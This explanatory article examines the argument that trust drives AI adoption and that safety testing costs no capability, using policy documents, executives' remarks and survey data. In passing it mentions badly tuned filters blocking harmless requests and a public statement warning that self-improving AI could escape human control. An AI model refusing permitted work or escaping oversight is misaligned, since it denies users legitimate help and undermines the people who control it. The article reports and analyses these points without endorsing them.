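# Trust in AI, Adoption and Safety Testing: Does Safety Cost Capability?

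## What is the claim about trust, testing and capability?

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is the willingness of people and organisations to rely on AI systems, or on the companies that make them, despite the risk of being hurt by errors or bad conduct. Management scholars, engineers and philosophers had studied trust for decades before it became a theme of AI policy in the late 2010s. Governments and AI companies took it up because they expected people to avoid AI they did not trust. Many of them also hold that developers can earn trust by testing their systems for safety, and that this does not make the systems less capable.

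Written out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. People use only the AI that they trust.
2. They trust AI that someone has shown to be safe.
3. Safety testing shows that an AI system is safe.
4. Safety testing does not make the system less capable.

Therefore a developer that wants people to adopt its AI should test it for safety.

Safety testing measures whether a system can cause harm or help a person cause it, and does not change the system. Capability is how well a model performs tasks. Developers usually report it as a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems.

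Each step may well be true of some system. But step 3 holds only for systems that pass. A test that finds a dangerous fault gives nobody a reason to trust the system, and the developer must then repair the fault, hold the system back or release it anyway, none of which step 4 covers. Step 1 depends heavily on the word "only". If people also use AI that they distrust, because it is handy or because their employer has bought it, the commercial reason for testing is weaker, though testing may still be the right thing to do. The steps also connect only if "trust" means the same thing in steps 1 and 2, which is less certain than it looks.

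### What trust is

Much of the research starts from a definition by three management scholars. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, expecting the other to do something that matters to the first party, whether or not the first party can monitor or control the other. The scholars had colleagues and managers in mind. Vulnerability is central to their definition, so trust is relevant only when something is at stake. They also pointed out that people can cooperate with someone they do not trust, for instance when a powerful boss would punish any bad conduct or when they have no alternative.

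By Mayer and colleagues' definition, an office worker who uses the company's chatbot because the company has cancelled every other tool, and who rereads each line before sending it, is using AI without trusting it. This example is enough to show, without a survey, that step 1 is false as a universal statement. The weaker claim that trust makes people more likely to use AI, or willing to use it for more tasks, could still be true.

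Lee and See applied the concept of trust to machines in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar systems. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, which trust guides but does not fully determine. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still not switch it on, because there is no time or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI that gives advice. It treats trust as a user's broad impression of the system and reliance as what the user does with each piece of advice. Experimenters therefore have to measure the two separately, and a poll that asks people whether they trust AI does not measure whether they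 use it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus some further ingredient, but they disagree about what the ingredient is. Annette Baier located the difference in how people react when things go wrong. People can feel betrayed by a friend they trusted, whereas they are disappointed when an alarm clock they rely on breaks. Whether AI can be trusted in this sense, or only relied on, is an open question. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) suggests that much depends on the developer's own approach. If the developer treats a system somewhat like a person, as Anthropic does with its model Claude, trust and honesty are at least applicable ideas. If the developer's case for safety rests on the system being nothing more than a tool, the developer does better to talk about reliability. The argument about adoption needs only the wider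 sense of trust, which is willingness to rely on a system or its maker when error or bad conduct could hurt you, though a company can betray its customers in a way that its software perhaps cannot.

Trustworthiness, as distinct from trust, is whether the system or its maker deserves that reliance, regardless of how people feel. Mayer and colleagues traced it to ability (skill in the task at hand), benevolence (wanting to do the other person good, apart from any profit motive) and integrity (keeping to principles that the other person accepts). In their example, a would-be mentor who is highly skilled but has no attachment to a younger colleague may tell management about a weakness the colleague confessed, while a well-meaning mentor who lacks skill may accidentally wreck the colleague's career.

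Because ability is on that list, safety and capability are hard to treat as simple opposites. If a developer makes a model safer but worse at its job, it strengthens one reason to trust the model and weakens another, and nobody can tell from the definition alone which effect will be larger. Lee and See adapted the list for machines as performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A test result mainly provides information about performance. Lee and See also reported, from research on relationships between people, that trust based only on reliable performance is more fragile than trust based on an understanding of the other party's motives.

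Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what a system can actually do. Too much trust leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Too little leads to disuse. Operators in some paper mills, for example, rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits. Developers and users can also have different interests in calibration. The four-step argument treats more trust as the goal, but a user wants trust that fits the task, and a good test of a bad system should make people trust it less.

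### Trust in an output, a product, a company or an institution

Suppose a hospital is thinking of buying a program that reads chest scans and marks possible tumours. A radiologist has to decide about one output, such as whether a marked patch is worth a biopsy. The head of the department judges the product over months and thousands of scans. The purchasing office judges the company, for example whether it will admit it if an update goes wrong. Most patients will never hear the company's name, and rely on the hospital and the regulator that allowed the device onto the market.

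These judgements can differ. Lee and See found no reliable relationship in the literature between people's general trust in institutions and their trust in a specific person. They noted that people trust an engineer they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the job. AI researchers have begun to make similar distinctions between the things people trust. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) describes an experiment with separate ratings for a human adviser, the adviser's AI assistant and the two as a team, to find out who gets the blame and the credit. In software work, *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) distinguishes a programmer, who can inspect and reject what an AI agent writes, from an organisation that depends on the agent's work and must consider accountability and long-term effects. *Understanding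 AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, traces a shift from seeing trustworthiness as a property of one system to seeing it as tied to the institutions around that system.

A safety test of the diagnostic assistant is evidence about the product. It is weaker evidence about any single scan, since a program that is right 95 times in 100 doesn't flag the five it gets wrong, and weaker still about how the company will act next year. Step 2 doesn't distinguish between these three. "They trust AI" could refer to any of them, but the test is mostly evidence about the product.

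### Degrees of adoption

Adoption means starting to use AI, and the hospital can do this in stages. In a trial, two radiologists might use the assistant for a week on old scans whose results they already know. This requires almost no trust because no patient can be harmed. In regular use, they run it on new scans every day and look at each result. In delegation, the hospital lets the assistant clear normal-looking scans that no doctor will then see. This requires the most trust, in the sense of Mayer and colleagues, because the patient is fully exposed to the assistant's mistakes.

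Deployment across an organisation is different again, because management makes the decision. If it installs the assistant at every site, staff will work with it whether they trust it or not. Public consent is broader still. It means that patients and voters accept the use of AI in medicine, though they never chose a particular product and may not know when one is in use.

Trust matters to online shoppers even before their first purchase. In *Inexperience and experience with online stores* (2003), Gefen, Karahanna and Straub found that trust in the seller influenced potential customers, while the usefulness of the website made no difference to them. Both mattered to repeat customers. This is probably because even a first purchase involves giving money and card details to a stranger. People need more trust when they have more to lose, and a free chatbot puts much less at risk than a shop does,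 at least on the first day. The importance of trust also varies between people. In *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026), Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues studied people who turn to chatbots for emotional support and found groups whose use depended on practical benefits and not on trust.

### Testing a system, changing it and delaying it

Talk of "safety" often runs together activities with quite different costs. The hospital's assistant can show how, with invented numbers.

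The vendor runs the assistant on 1,000 stored scans, 50 of which show cancer. The assistant finds 45 of the cancers and misses five. This safety test takes money and staff time, but it doesn't change the assistant. In this narrow sense, step 4 is true almost by definition, because measuring something without altering it cannot make it worse.

Three of the five misses were on blurred scans, so the vendor changes the assistant to decline blurred scans and send them to a radiologist. This is a safety measure, a change made to reduce harm. Other kinds include further training, filtering the system's output, and removing material from its training data. Suppose 80 of the scans were blurred and six of those showed cancer, of which the assistant used to find three. It now reads the other 920 scans and finds 42 of the 44 cancers in them, or 95%, compared with 90% before. But out of all 50 cancers,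 it now finds 42 instead of 45, and the radiologists have to read 80 scans without its help. Whether the assistant has become less capable depends on how one scores the scans it declines. Researchers call capability lost to a safety measure a safety tax, and one has to measure it case by case.

The vendor could instead leave the assistant unchanged and delay its release for six months while outside doctors try it. The delay would not make the assistant less capable, but patients would go without any help it would have given during those months, and a competitor might sell the hospital something else. By the time the assistant is released, a newer rival may also have surpassed it.

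These activities are linked in practice, which is probably why people confuse them. When testing uncovers a fault, the developer needs to change the system and then test it again, because the old result of 45 out of 50 no longer describes the product on sale. A developer that takes testing seriously is therefore also committing itself to making changes. Evidence that measuring a model did it no harm supports step 4 as written, but not the broader promise that listeners are likely to hear, that making a model safe takes nothing away from its capability.

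### Where the claim came from

Early research on why people take up new software did not give trust a central place. In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Davis (1989) proposed the two explanations named in the title and tested them in two studies covering 152 users and four programs. Usefulness had a correlation of 0.63 with how much people said they used a program and 0.85 with how much they expected to use it, where 1 is a perfect match. For ease of use, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.59. Correlations between people's opinions of a program and their own reports of using it are not strong evidence of cause. Still, this model, which did not include trust, became the standard one for technology acceptance.

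Online shopping changed that. Gefen, Karahanna and Straub (2003), in *Trust and TAM in Online Shopping*, added trust to Davis's model and found it as important as usefulness and ease of use in what experienced shoppers intended to do. But they meant trust in the seller. They explicitly excluded trust in the technology because, they argued, a technology can be capable and reliable but has no integrity or benevolence. Their finding fits step 1 fairly well if it is read as a finding about trust in companies.

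European officials turned the idea into AI policy. In December 2018 an expert group set up by the European Commission published draft guidelines that called an ethical approach key to competitiveness, because "it will generate user trust and facilitate broader uptake of AI". The final version, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), calls for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, and sets out seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy, transparency and accountability. Another of the seven combines safety with technical robustness and includes accuracy. This definition makes part of capability a part of safety, so it would be unsurprising to find that the two go together. In July 2020 the group added a checklist for developers and users of AI to assess themselves, but this leaves open whether outsiders should believe the results.

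The United States government made a similar argument that December. In Executive Order 13960 (Federal Register, 2020), President Donald Trump told federal agencies that the "ongoing adoption and acceptance of AI will depend significantly on public trust." This is more careful than step 1, since "significantly" leaves room for other causes. The order set nine principles for civilian agencies. One required regular testing and a way to switch off any AI that performed inconsistently with its intended use, so the order allowed for systems failing their tests. Neither the order nor the European draft claims that testing leaves capability untouched. The closest statement in the draft is that its guidelines were not meant to stifle innovation, which describes their aim rather than their effect on capability.

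## How do companies and governments make the case in talks?

Company leaders often state the link between trust and adoption more strongly than the officials who wrote it into policy. In October 2024 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said at the company's AI Tour in London that trust would be "core to all the diffusion" of AI. He then said the line that Moore's report of the speech uses as its title, *If you don't trust it, you're not going to use it*. This is step 1 of the argument, that people use only the AI they trust. Trump's 2020 executive order softened the same claim with the word "significantly".

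Nadella offered Microsoft's principles on data security, governance and privacy as grounds for trusting the company. A firm deciding whether to let Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, read its files will care about all of these. So the remark is fairly plausible if "you" means the firm's purchasing department, and less so if it means an employee who finds Copilot installed on her computer. The remark also doesn't address the other three steps. For example, a firm can be sure that its files are secure without knowing how often the assistant makes mistakes.

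Daniela Amodei is president and co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In a 2026 talk at Stanford's business school, an interviewer asked her what hinders AI adoption outside Silicon Valley (transcript in McDowell, 2026). She answered that many people are not yet comfortable with AI or don't know how to use it well, that users are more often men and college graduates, and that people in rich countries are more anxious about it than people in developing ones. She did not list a lack of safety testing as a reason. She also admitted to asking an AI tool things she could have looked up and then blindly trusting the reply, though "sometimes Claude is wrong".

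Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, has described a public that doesn't fit Nadella's sentence very well. In a 2026 post reported by TechSpot, Smith urged other technology leaders to listen when students show disdain for pro-AI speakers at graduation events, because young people have usually been the keenest to take up new technology. He says the graduates see the benefits of AI but want to decide for themselves what role it will have. His answer to them was about work: "If the world's people don't have jobs, then neither do we." If he is right about the cause of the backlash, a company could publish excellent safety test results without answering the objection, because safety tests don't measure whether graduates will get jobs.

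### Safety as a selling point

The Stanford interviewer also asked how a company devoted to AI safety manages the tension between safety and revenue. Daniela Amodei said that the two conflict less than people expect, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, and no business wants Claude to hallucinate (state false things as fact) more often. "It's actually really good for business to be safe," she said. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, had similarly reported in December that the company's focus on safety was helping it win large corporate customers, though that claim needs evidence about sales to support it.

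This supports step 2, that people trust AI that someone has shown to be safe, and it supplies the commercial motive in the conclusion. But the argument depends heavily on the choice of example. When Claude hallucinates a court case, the law firm that paid for Claude suffers, so the firm will gladly pay for a version that hallucinates less. A few minutes earlier, though, Amodei had defined safety much more broadly, to include child safety, the integrity of elections, and stopping people from using Claude to develop chemical and biological weapons. When Claude refuses to help a stranger with a pathogen, the law firm gains almost nothing, and the benefit goes to members of the public who have no contract with Anthropic. Some customers may care about them anyway, or may fear the scandal, but businesses' desire for reliable software doesn't show that they will pay to prevent harms to outsiders,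 which include the worst harms.

Amodei said safety and business had been fully aligned "until pretty recently", and the tension now is about time. Anthropic had declined to release its Mythos-class model to all its customers because people could use it for cyber warfare, and it wanted to allow more time to patch vulnerable software. She said telling this to customers who wanted the model was "uncomfortable".

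Her brother, Dario Amodei, has been blunter about the downsides. In February 2026 he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic was under enormous commercial pressure and that its safety work made things "even harder". *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also quotes him calling the pressure to survive economically while keeping the company's values "just incredible". The same month, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development on its own if necessary.

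The siblings' statements can probably both be true. A reputation for safety may bring in customers, while the safety work uses money, staff and months that a rival spends on its next model. But someone who heard only the Stanford remark about business would not guess that safety work takes up these resources.

### A minister who denied the trade-off

Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, gave the plainest denial that safety holds back progress. In *Conversation with Committee on Generative AI*, a late-2023 transcript from the Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang said the ministry made its decisions in the belief that "there should be no trade-offs between progress and safety".

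The word "should" matters because it makes avoiding trade-offs a goal for officials, who can hold to it without knowing whether anyone can reach it. Tang's ministry was responsible for progress, safety and public participation, which most governments divide among several ministries, and Tang has called avoiding trade-offs the ministry's criterion of success. When the journalist Stephanie Flanders heard the same explanation in an interview published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, she objected that Tang did "still have a tradeoff".

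Tang's argument from the pandemic is stronger than the slogan suggests. Many people at the time assumed that protecting public health meant harming the economy, and Tang thinks people make the same mistake about safety and progress in AI. Taiwan's contact tracing shows how good design can avoid such a trade-off. A shop or restaurant displayed a code containing a random 15-digit number. Visitors scanned the code and texted the number to a government line. The venue learned nothing about them, and the phone companies that stored the messages for about 28 days did not know which place a number stood for. Health officials could still warn people who had been in the same place as an infected person. Anyone who had assumed that tracing required giving up privacy would not have looked for this system. But a good design for contact tracing doesn't guarantee that an equally good one exists for an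 AI model with knowledge of virology.

Tang also mentioned an October 2023 experiment on AI itself, in which Anthropic trained a model on principles that members of the public had helped write and compared it with a model trained on the company's own principles. According to Tang, the two were equally capable and the public's version was fairer. This is evidence for a narrower claim than step 4 or the broader promise behind it. Both models had gone through safety training, so the comparison suggests that one set of principles reduces capability no more than the other. Finding out how much either set reduces capability would require a comparison with a model trained without any principles.

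In the same conversation, Tang advised against releasing dangerous new models, even as a paid online service, until society had strengthened its defences. If testers found that a model had a sixth of what it needed to cause serious harm, Tang thought they should allow for the possibility that malicious people already had the rest. This advice is sensible, but following it would delay releases, so the minister who denied any trade-off between progress and safety was willing to slow progress for a while.

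### Comparisons with cars, laboratories and people

At WIRED magazine's Big Interview event in December 2025, Daniela Amodei compared AI safety work with car crash tests. The comparison suits step 4 very well, because a crash test wrecks one car without making the others any slower. It also lends some support to step 3, that testing shows a system to be safe, because most buyers have a rough idea of what a crash rating means.

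A crash-test rating applies to other cars of the same design only because they are built alike and will meet similar accidents. Language models are used less predictably, since some users look for weak spots and many more type things that no tester thought of. In early 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that developers and government institutes can test a model in advance, but "there's no way to be sure" what it can do until a million people have used it. He compared the model to a human being, because no quality engineer could guarantee that a given person will never behave badly in a particular way. If that comparison is right, a safety test is closer to a job interview than to a crash test. Interviews are useful, but they prove little about how someone will behave over the next ten years.

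The other car comparison, usually that good brakes let a driver go faster, is a different argument. Brakes are part of the car, so they correspond to a safety measure rather than a test. The claim is also bolder than step 4, because it holds that safety adds to the capability people can actually use. This must sometimes be true. An accountant may well let an AI agent process more invoices if she can undo whatever it does. However, she bears the consequences of its mistakes, just as the driver is in the car when it crashes. The comparison is much weaker for harms to strangers. Brakes also work only when somebody presses the pedal, while a badly tuned filter will block harmless requests.

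At the Council, Dario Amodei also compared Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, its rules for handling riskier models, to the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. The policy sorts models into similar levels. A model at the third level could guide an unskilled person through work on biological, chemical or radiological weapons that now takes something like a doctorate in virology. He estimated that this would raise the number of people capable of such destruction from tens of thousands to tens of millions. Models at this level need stronger security and must refuse requests for help with these weapons.

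This comparison is more candid than the one with crash tests because it covers what the developer must do if a test result is alarming. But it still relies on Amodei's optimistic view that Anthropic could remove a "very narrow range of dangerous tasks" without harming the product commercially. When the interviewer pressed him, he acknowledged a difficulty. Someone may claim to be a Stanford virology student who needs help with coursework, and the model has to judge whether that is true.

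His sister's favourite comparison at Stanford was with social media companies. She said their founders never set out to cause eating disorders among teenage girls, but pursued rapid growth without thinking through what could go wrong, and that Anthropic means to learn from this. The comparison is a good argument for foresight, but it fits poorly with the idea that safety is good for business. By her own account, these companies grew at unprecedented speed while neglecting safety. People adopted their products in enormous numbers despite the harm.

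### "Responsible" as a word for ordinary quality work

Google held a Responsible AI Summit in Paris in 2024, some months before governments met there to discuss AI. In a keynote, Laurie Richardson, the company's vice president of trust and safety, said its teams were developing "testing, training and red-teaming techniques" so that its products would be "both bold and responsible" when they reached the market. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.

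The phrase "bold and responsible" implies that a developer can have both capability and safety, which is the broader promise behind step 4, but Richardson gave no measurements to support it. She also put testing in the same phrase as training, although only training changes the model and could make it worse. Much of what she described was the routine work of a large internet company. Google was using AI to find counterfeit goods and disinformation, had in one quarter doubled the number of languages its on-device safety filters covered, and was helping to develop labels that record how someone made or edited a picture. These are useful, but most concern how Google polices its services and informs its users, and a listener could not tell from them how Google's own models perform when someone tries to misuse them.

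Richardson said it was critically important to maintain "trust in AI's potential". That differs from being willing to rely on a product. A person may believe that AI will one day predict floods and discover drugs, as Richardson hoped, and still not let a chatbot fill in their tax return.

Daniela Amodei also stretches the word "safety" when she gives fewer hallucinations as an example of it, as the European Commission's guidelines did by including accuracy. The difficult cases are those in which a model works very well for someone who means harm. To prevent that, a developer might have to make the product less useful to some honest customers too, and defining responsibility as good workmanship doesn't help the developer decide whether to do so.

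### Safety as an obstacle

At the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The Washington Times (2025) quotes him as saying, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He said it would be won by building, from power plants to chip factories.

The jibe has a serious argument behind it. Vance expected AI to bring new jobs, better healthcare and stronger national security, and a government that restricts AI gives up some of these benefits or gets them late. This loss attracts less attention than a scandal because nobody can name the patient who would have lived if a treatment had arrived sooner. Dario Amodei accepts much of this argument. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that regulatory policy could decide whether AI-assisted cures take five years or thirty to reach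 people.

Vance also argued that restricting AI now would unfairly favour companies that are already large, according to Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), a transcript of the speech. He gave the example of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. He said small firms have to choose between endless legal costs and the risk of huge fines, and some have blocked European users. To illustrate with invented figures, a compulsory audit costing $1 million would take 0.01% of revenue from a company with $10 billion in revenue, but half from one with $2 million. If such rules drive small firms out, customers end up with fewer products, and perhaps worse ones, even though no test has made any model less capable.

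Vance objected to regulation and excessive caution, not to companies that test their models voluntarily and release them on schedule, so his speech does not really contradict step 4. He did reject the political conclusion that many people draw from the argument, that governments should require testing. He also used the word "trust" in a different sense. Trump's order four years earlier had named the public as the group whose trust was needed. Vance said the world needs international rules that foster AI instead of strangling it in order to create trust between America and its partners, by which he meant the trust of developers and allied governments in regulators.

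Vance did not dismiss safety altogether. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), a favourable opinion piece, includes his caveat that safety concerns do not all "go out the window". Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who disagrees with Vance about how burdensome some safety rules are, wrote in *Emergency blog post* that the caveat was in some respects a stronger acknowledgement of the problem than a leaked draft of the summit's statement. He also shared Vance's worries about bureaucracy and about industry capturing its regulators.

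Many in business and politics welcomed the change of emphasis. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, called it a much-needed shift. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised a vision of "permissionless innovation", meaning that people may try a technology without first asking a regulator. European leaders moved partly in the same direction. Tech Brew (2025) noted that the organisers had replaced "Safety" with "Action" in the summit's name and that Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, promised to cut red tape. In 2018, the Commission's experts had called ethics a key to competitiveness.

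### The charge of ethics washing

While Vance accused governments of taking safety talk too seriously, other critics accuse companies and officials of "ethics washing", which means using ethical language to look responsible while avoiding rules or costs. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who had belonged to the expert group that wrote the European Commission's guidelines, made this charge in a German newspaper in April 2019. He complained that the group had given up the "red lines" he had helped to draft, which would have ruled out uses such as lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. The European Union later banned social scoring in its AI Act, so the non-binding guidelines did not prevent a law on at least that point.

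Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, makes a similar criticism of Anthropic. She argues that the company's safety policy has always focused on possible future catastrophes and neglected present harms such as chatbots' everyday errors. An article on the institute's site reports her view that Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself and was now dropping it. Besides doubting Anthropic's sincerity, she disagrees with Daniela Amodei about everyday errors. Amodei describes them as the part of safety that customers reward a company for fixing, while Khlaaf thinks Anthropic has neglected them.

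The accusation reached a much larger public on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organised, accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also says the company "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public", has quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reports that about 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November.

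Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, pointed out that the signers included Nobel and Turing prize winners as well as Guillaume Verdon, who promotes the fastest possible development of AI under the name Beff Jezos. Nate Soares, who wants to stop the race to superintelligence, signed too. People with such different views are unlikely to be repeating one faction's grievance, which gives their agreement some weight. But they probably don't agree on a remedy, and several of them have founded AI companies of their own. Their complaint about self-serving regulation is in line with Vance's speech.

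The statement is a three-sentence accusation that presents no evidence about Claude. It is about the company's conduct, which is a fair subject because a buyer who trusts Claude because of a test may still want to know whether its maker will keep a promise when doing so becomes expensive. Some insiders also doubt this. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced in September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), he said that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety.

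When a 2026 report on companies' safety practices criticised Mistral, the French developer objected to the report's method. Mistral publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that customers can add the controls they need. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the company said that "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" was itself a risk. Dario Amodei would agree with part of that. Rogelberg (2026) quotes him as "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies make these decisions. He has also asked for more regulation, the sort of request his critics call self-serving.

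Anthropic's main defence is that it has to compete to do any good. In Time's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei argued that one must build powerful systems to learn their dangers, and that a successful cautious company can start a "race to the top" in which rivals copy its safety practices. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said this had already happened, with other companies publishing scaling policies within months of Anthropic's. However, companies can easily copy a policy or abandon it later.

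His interviewer there had told him that a cynic would call the company's mission "all marketing". Amodei replied with examples of what Anthropic had given up. It had paid a team for years to study the inner workings of AI models, work that had no commercial value at the time. It had also held back the first version of Claude for about six months, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and so gave up a chance to be first. This is a good answer to the cynic, since a company that wanted only to appear cautious would have given up less. But it sits awkwardly with the claim that safety is good for business. Outsiders can learn more about a company's motives from a precaution that hurts its business than from a profitable one, but the company must then keep up that precaution under the commercial pressure that Amodei described a year later.

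## Do people use AI only when they trust it?

Nadella's remark that people won't use AI they don't trust can be checked against the many polls that ask people both how they use AI and how much they trust it. In the main surveys, more people use AI than say they trust it, so exceptions to step 1 are common. This doesn't show how much trust increases use, or whether some kinds of use depend on it.

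### The gap between use and trust

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed American adults by telephone in March 2026. Only 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information almost all of the time (3%) or most of the time (18%). Another 49% said only some of the time, and 27% said hardly ever. Yet 51% had used AI to research a topic they were curious about, and 20% had used it for medical advice. The share who had used it for research was up from 37% in April 2025, although trust had barely changed.

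At least 30% of adults must have used AI for research while trusting it less than most of the time, and the share would be higher if some of the 21% had not used it for research. That minimum is nearly three in five of the people who research with AI.

These people may not strongly distrust AI. Someone who answers "only some of the time" may have calibrated trust, in Lee and See's sense, because that answer fairly describes a tool that is good at recipes and bad at drug doses. A question about AI in general also doesn't measure what someone thought of the particular AI answer they relied on.

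Other wordings produce the same gap, though. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed people in 47 countries on behalf of the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, which helped pay for the work. Two thirds used AI regularly and on purpose, but less than half were willing to trust it, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). People had more faith in AI's technical ability than in its safety, its security or its effect on society, and Gillespie and colleagues think this helps to explain why people use it despite their worries. If they are right, this is a problem for the four-step argument, because people already use AI despite the worries that safety testing addresses.

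The polling firm YouGov found in December 2025 that 28% of British adults trusted AI at least somewhat to provide information or recommendations, while 59% had used it in the past year. Half of Britons now use it every week, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*. DSIT, the British government's science and technology department, found that 59% had used generative AI in the previous three months and 74% were concerned that the information might be inaccurate.

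National totals can't show whether the people who use AI are the same people who distrust it. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), from a research organisation at the University of Chicago, breaks trust down by how often people use AI in their personal lives. It found that 80% of daily users reported some or a lot of trust in AI's information, compared with 73% of weekly users, 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who never used it. People who use AI more often are more likely to trust it, but weighting these figures by group size gives a rough estimate that a third of all users have little or no trust in what AI tells them. Trust doesn't always lead to use either, since one in five people who never use AI have at least some trust in it.

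The most recent large American survey has the highest figure for use. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool by the summer of 2026.

| Survey | When and whom | Use | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues | November 2024 to January 2025; 48,340 people in 47 countries, online | 66% use AI regularly | 46% are willing to trust it |
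| NORC | November 2025; 1,090 US adults | 62% use it at least occasionally in personal life | 50% have some or a lot of trust in its information |
| YouGov | December 2025; 1,287 UK adults, online | 59% used it in the past year | 28% trust it for information |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | March 2026; 1,397 US adults, by telephone | 51% have used it for research | 21% trust it most of the time or more |
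| Rutgers | July and August 2026; 5,154 US adults, online | 72% have used a major AI tool | 46% have confidence in it to act in the public interest |

The trust column mixes beliefs about AI's accuracy, willingness to rely on it and confidence in its effect on the public, so the column doesn't show a trend. The surveys also differ in sample quality. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), published by Our World in Data, compares five American surveys that chose people at random. It excludes polls that anyone can sign up for, because they can be badly wrong. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% in a random sample asked the same question. The Rutgers survey would not meet this standard, because it drew on a commercial panel and used quotas. Quinnipiac's survey does meet it and still has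 a 30-point gap between use and trust, so poor sampling is unlikely to explain the pattern.

Roser's five surveys measure whether people feel positive or negative about AI, not whether they trust or use it. They agree closely that more Americans feel negative than positive. In a Pew survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. That ratio is more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021. Gallup's survey of 3,270 adults in May also found that only 9% had a positive view. Ipsos polled 2,545 adults in October, and 17% called AI extremely bad for society, while 2% called it extremely good. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of 1,320 adults in June and July also found more negative views than positive ones. Enthusiasm therefore doesn't explain why so many Americans use AI.

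### What developers mean by trust

Software developers are a good test of step 1 because they use AI for hours a day and can often tell when it is wrong. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, received 30,903 responses from 169 countries to its *Developer Survey 2026*. It says 87% of developers now have some trust in AI's output, compared with 31% the year before.

A rise of 56 points in a year would be extraordinary, and it is almost certainly an artefact of the wording. These were the options that developers could choose from in 2026, with the share of the 14,304 respondents who chose each:

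- I trust it when I can easily verify the output: 48.0%
- I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions: 16.3%
- I trust it for low-risk work tasks only: 16.3%
- I do not trust it for most work tasks: 12.3%
- I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions: 6.6%
- Not sure, or I do not use AI tools: 0.5%

Stack Overflow got 87% by adding up the four answers that begin with "I trust it", three of which go on to limit that trust. The 2025 survey used a scale from high trust to high distrust, so comparing the two results is invalid. A programmer who reads every line of AI code before accepting it could well have marked herself as distrustful in 2025. In 2026 she would have picked the first option and joined the 87% without changing her mind. It would be equally invalid to add up only the two answers that mention "many tasks", which total 23%, and report that trust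 had fallen.

On its own, the 2026 question is more informative than most because it covers the conditions under which people trust AI. The most popular answer, accepting output only after verifying it, hardly describes trust in Mayer and colleagues' sense, because developers who do this are taking care not to be vulnerable. Nearly half of a profession that depends heavily on AI has therefore described a way of using it that needs little trust.

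### How well trust predicts use

Totals like these are weak evidence of whether trust makes people more likely to use AI. To find out, researchers measure trust and use in the same people, along with other factors that might affect use, and estimate how much each factor contributes.

Braun and Khafizov (2026), in *The AI Adaptation Gap in Higher Education*, studied students, teachers and administrators at a large university that trains teachers. Their main analysis covers 1,254 people and looks at how often they used AI to write substantial amounts of text, summarise and come up with ideas. Perceived usefulness had a standardised coefficient of 0.322, about three times the 0.106 for trust. The coefficient was 0.268 for self-rated competence and 0.099 for length of experience. The trust coefficient means that if two people differ in trust by one standard deviation, a typical amount, and are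 alike on everything else in the analysis, their expected use differs by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

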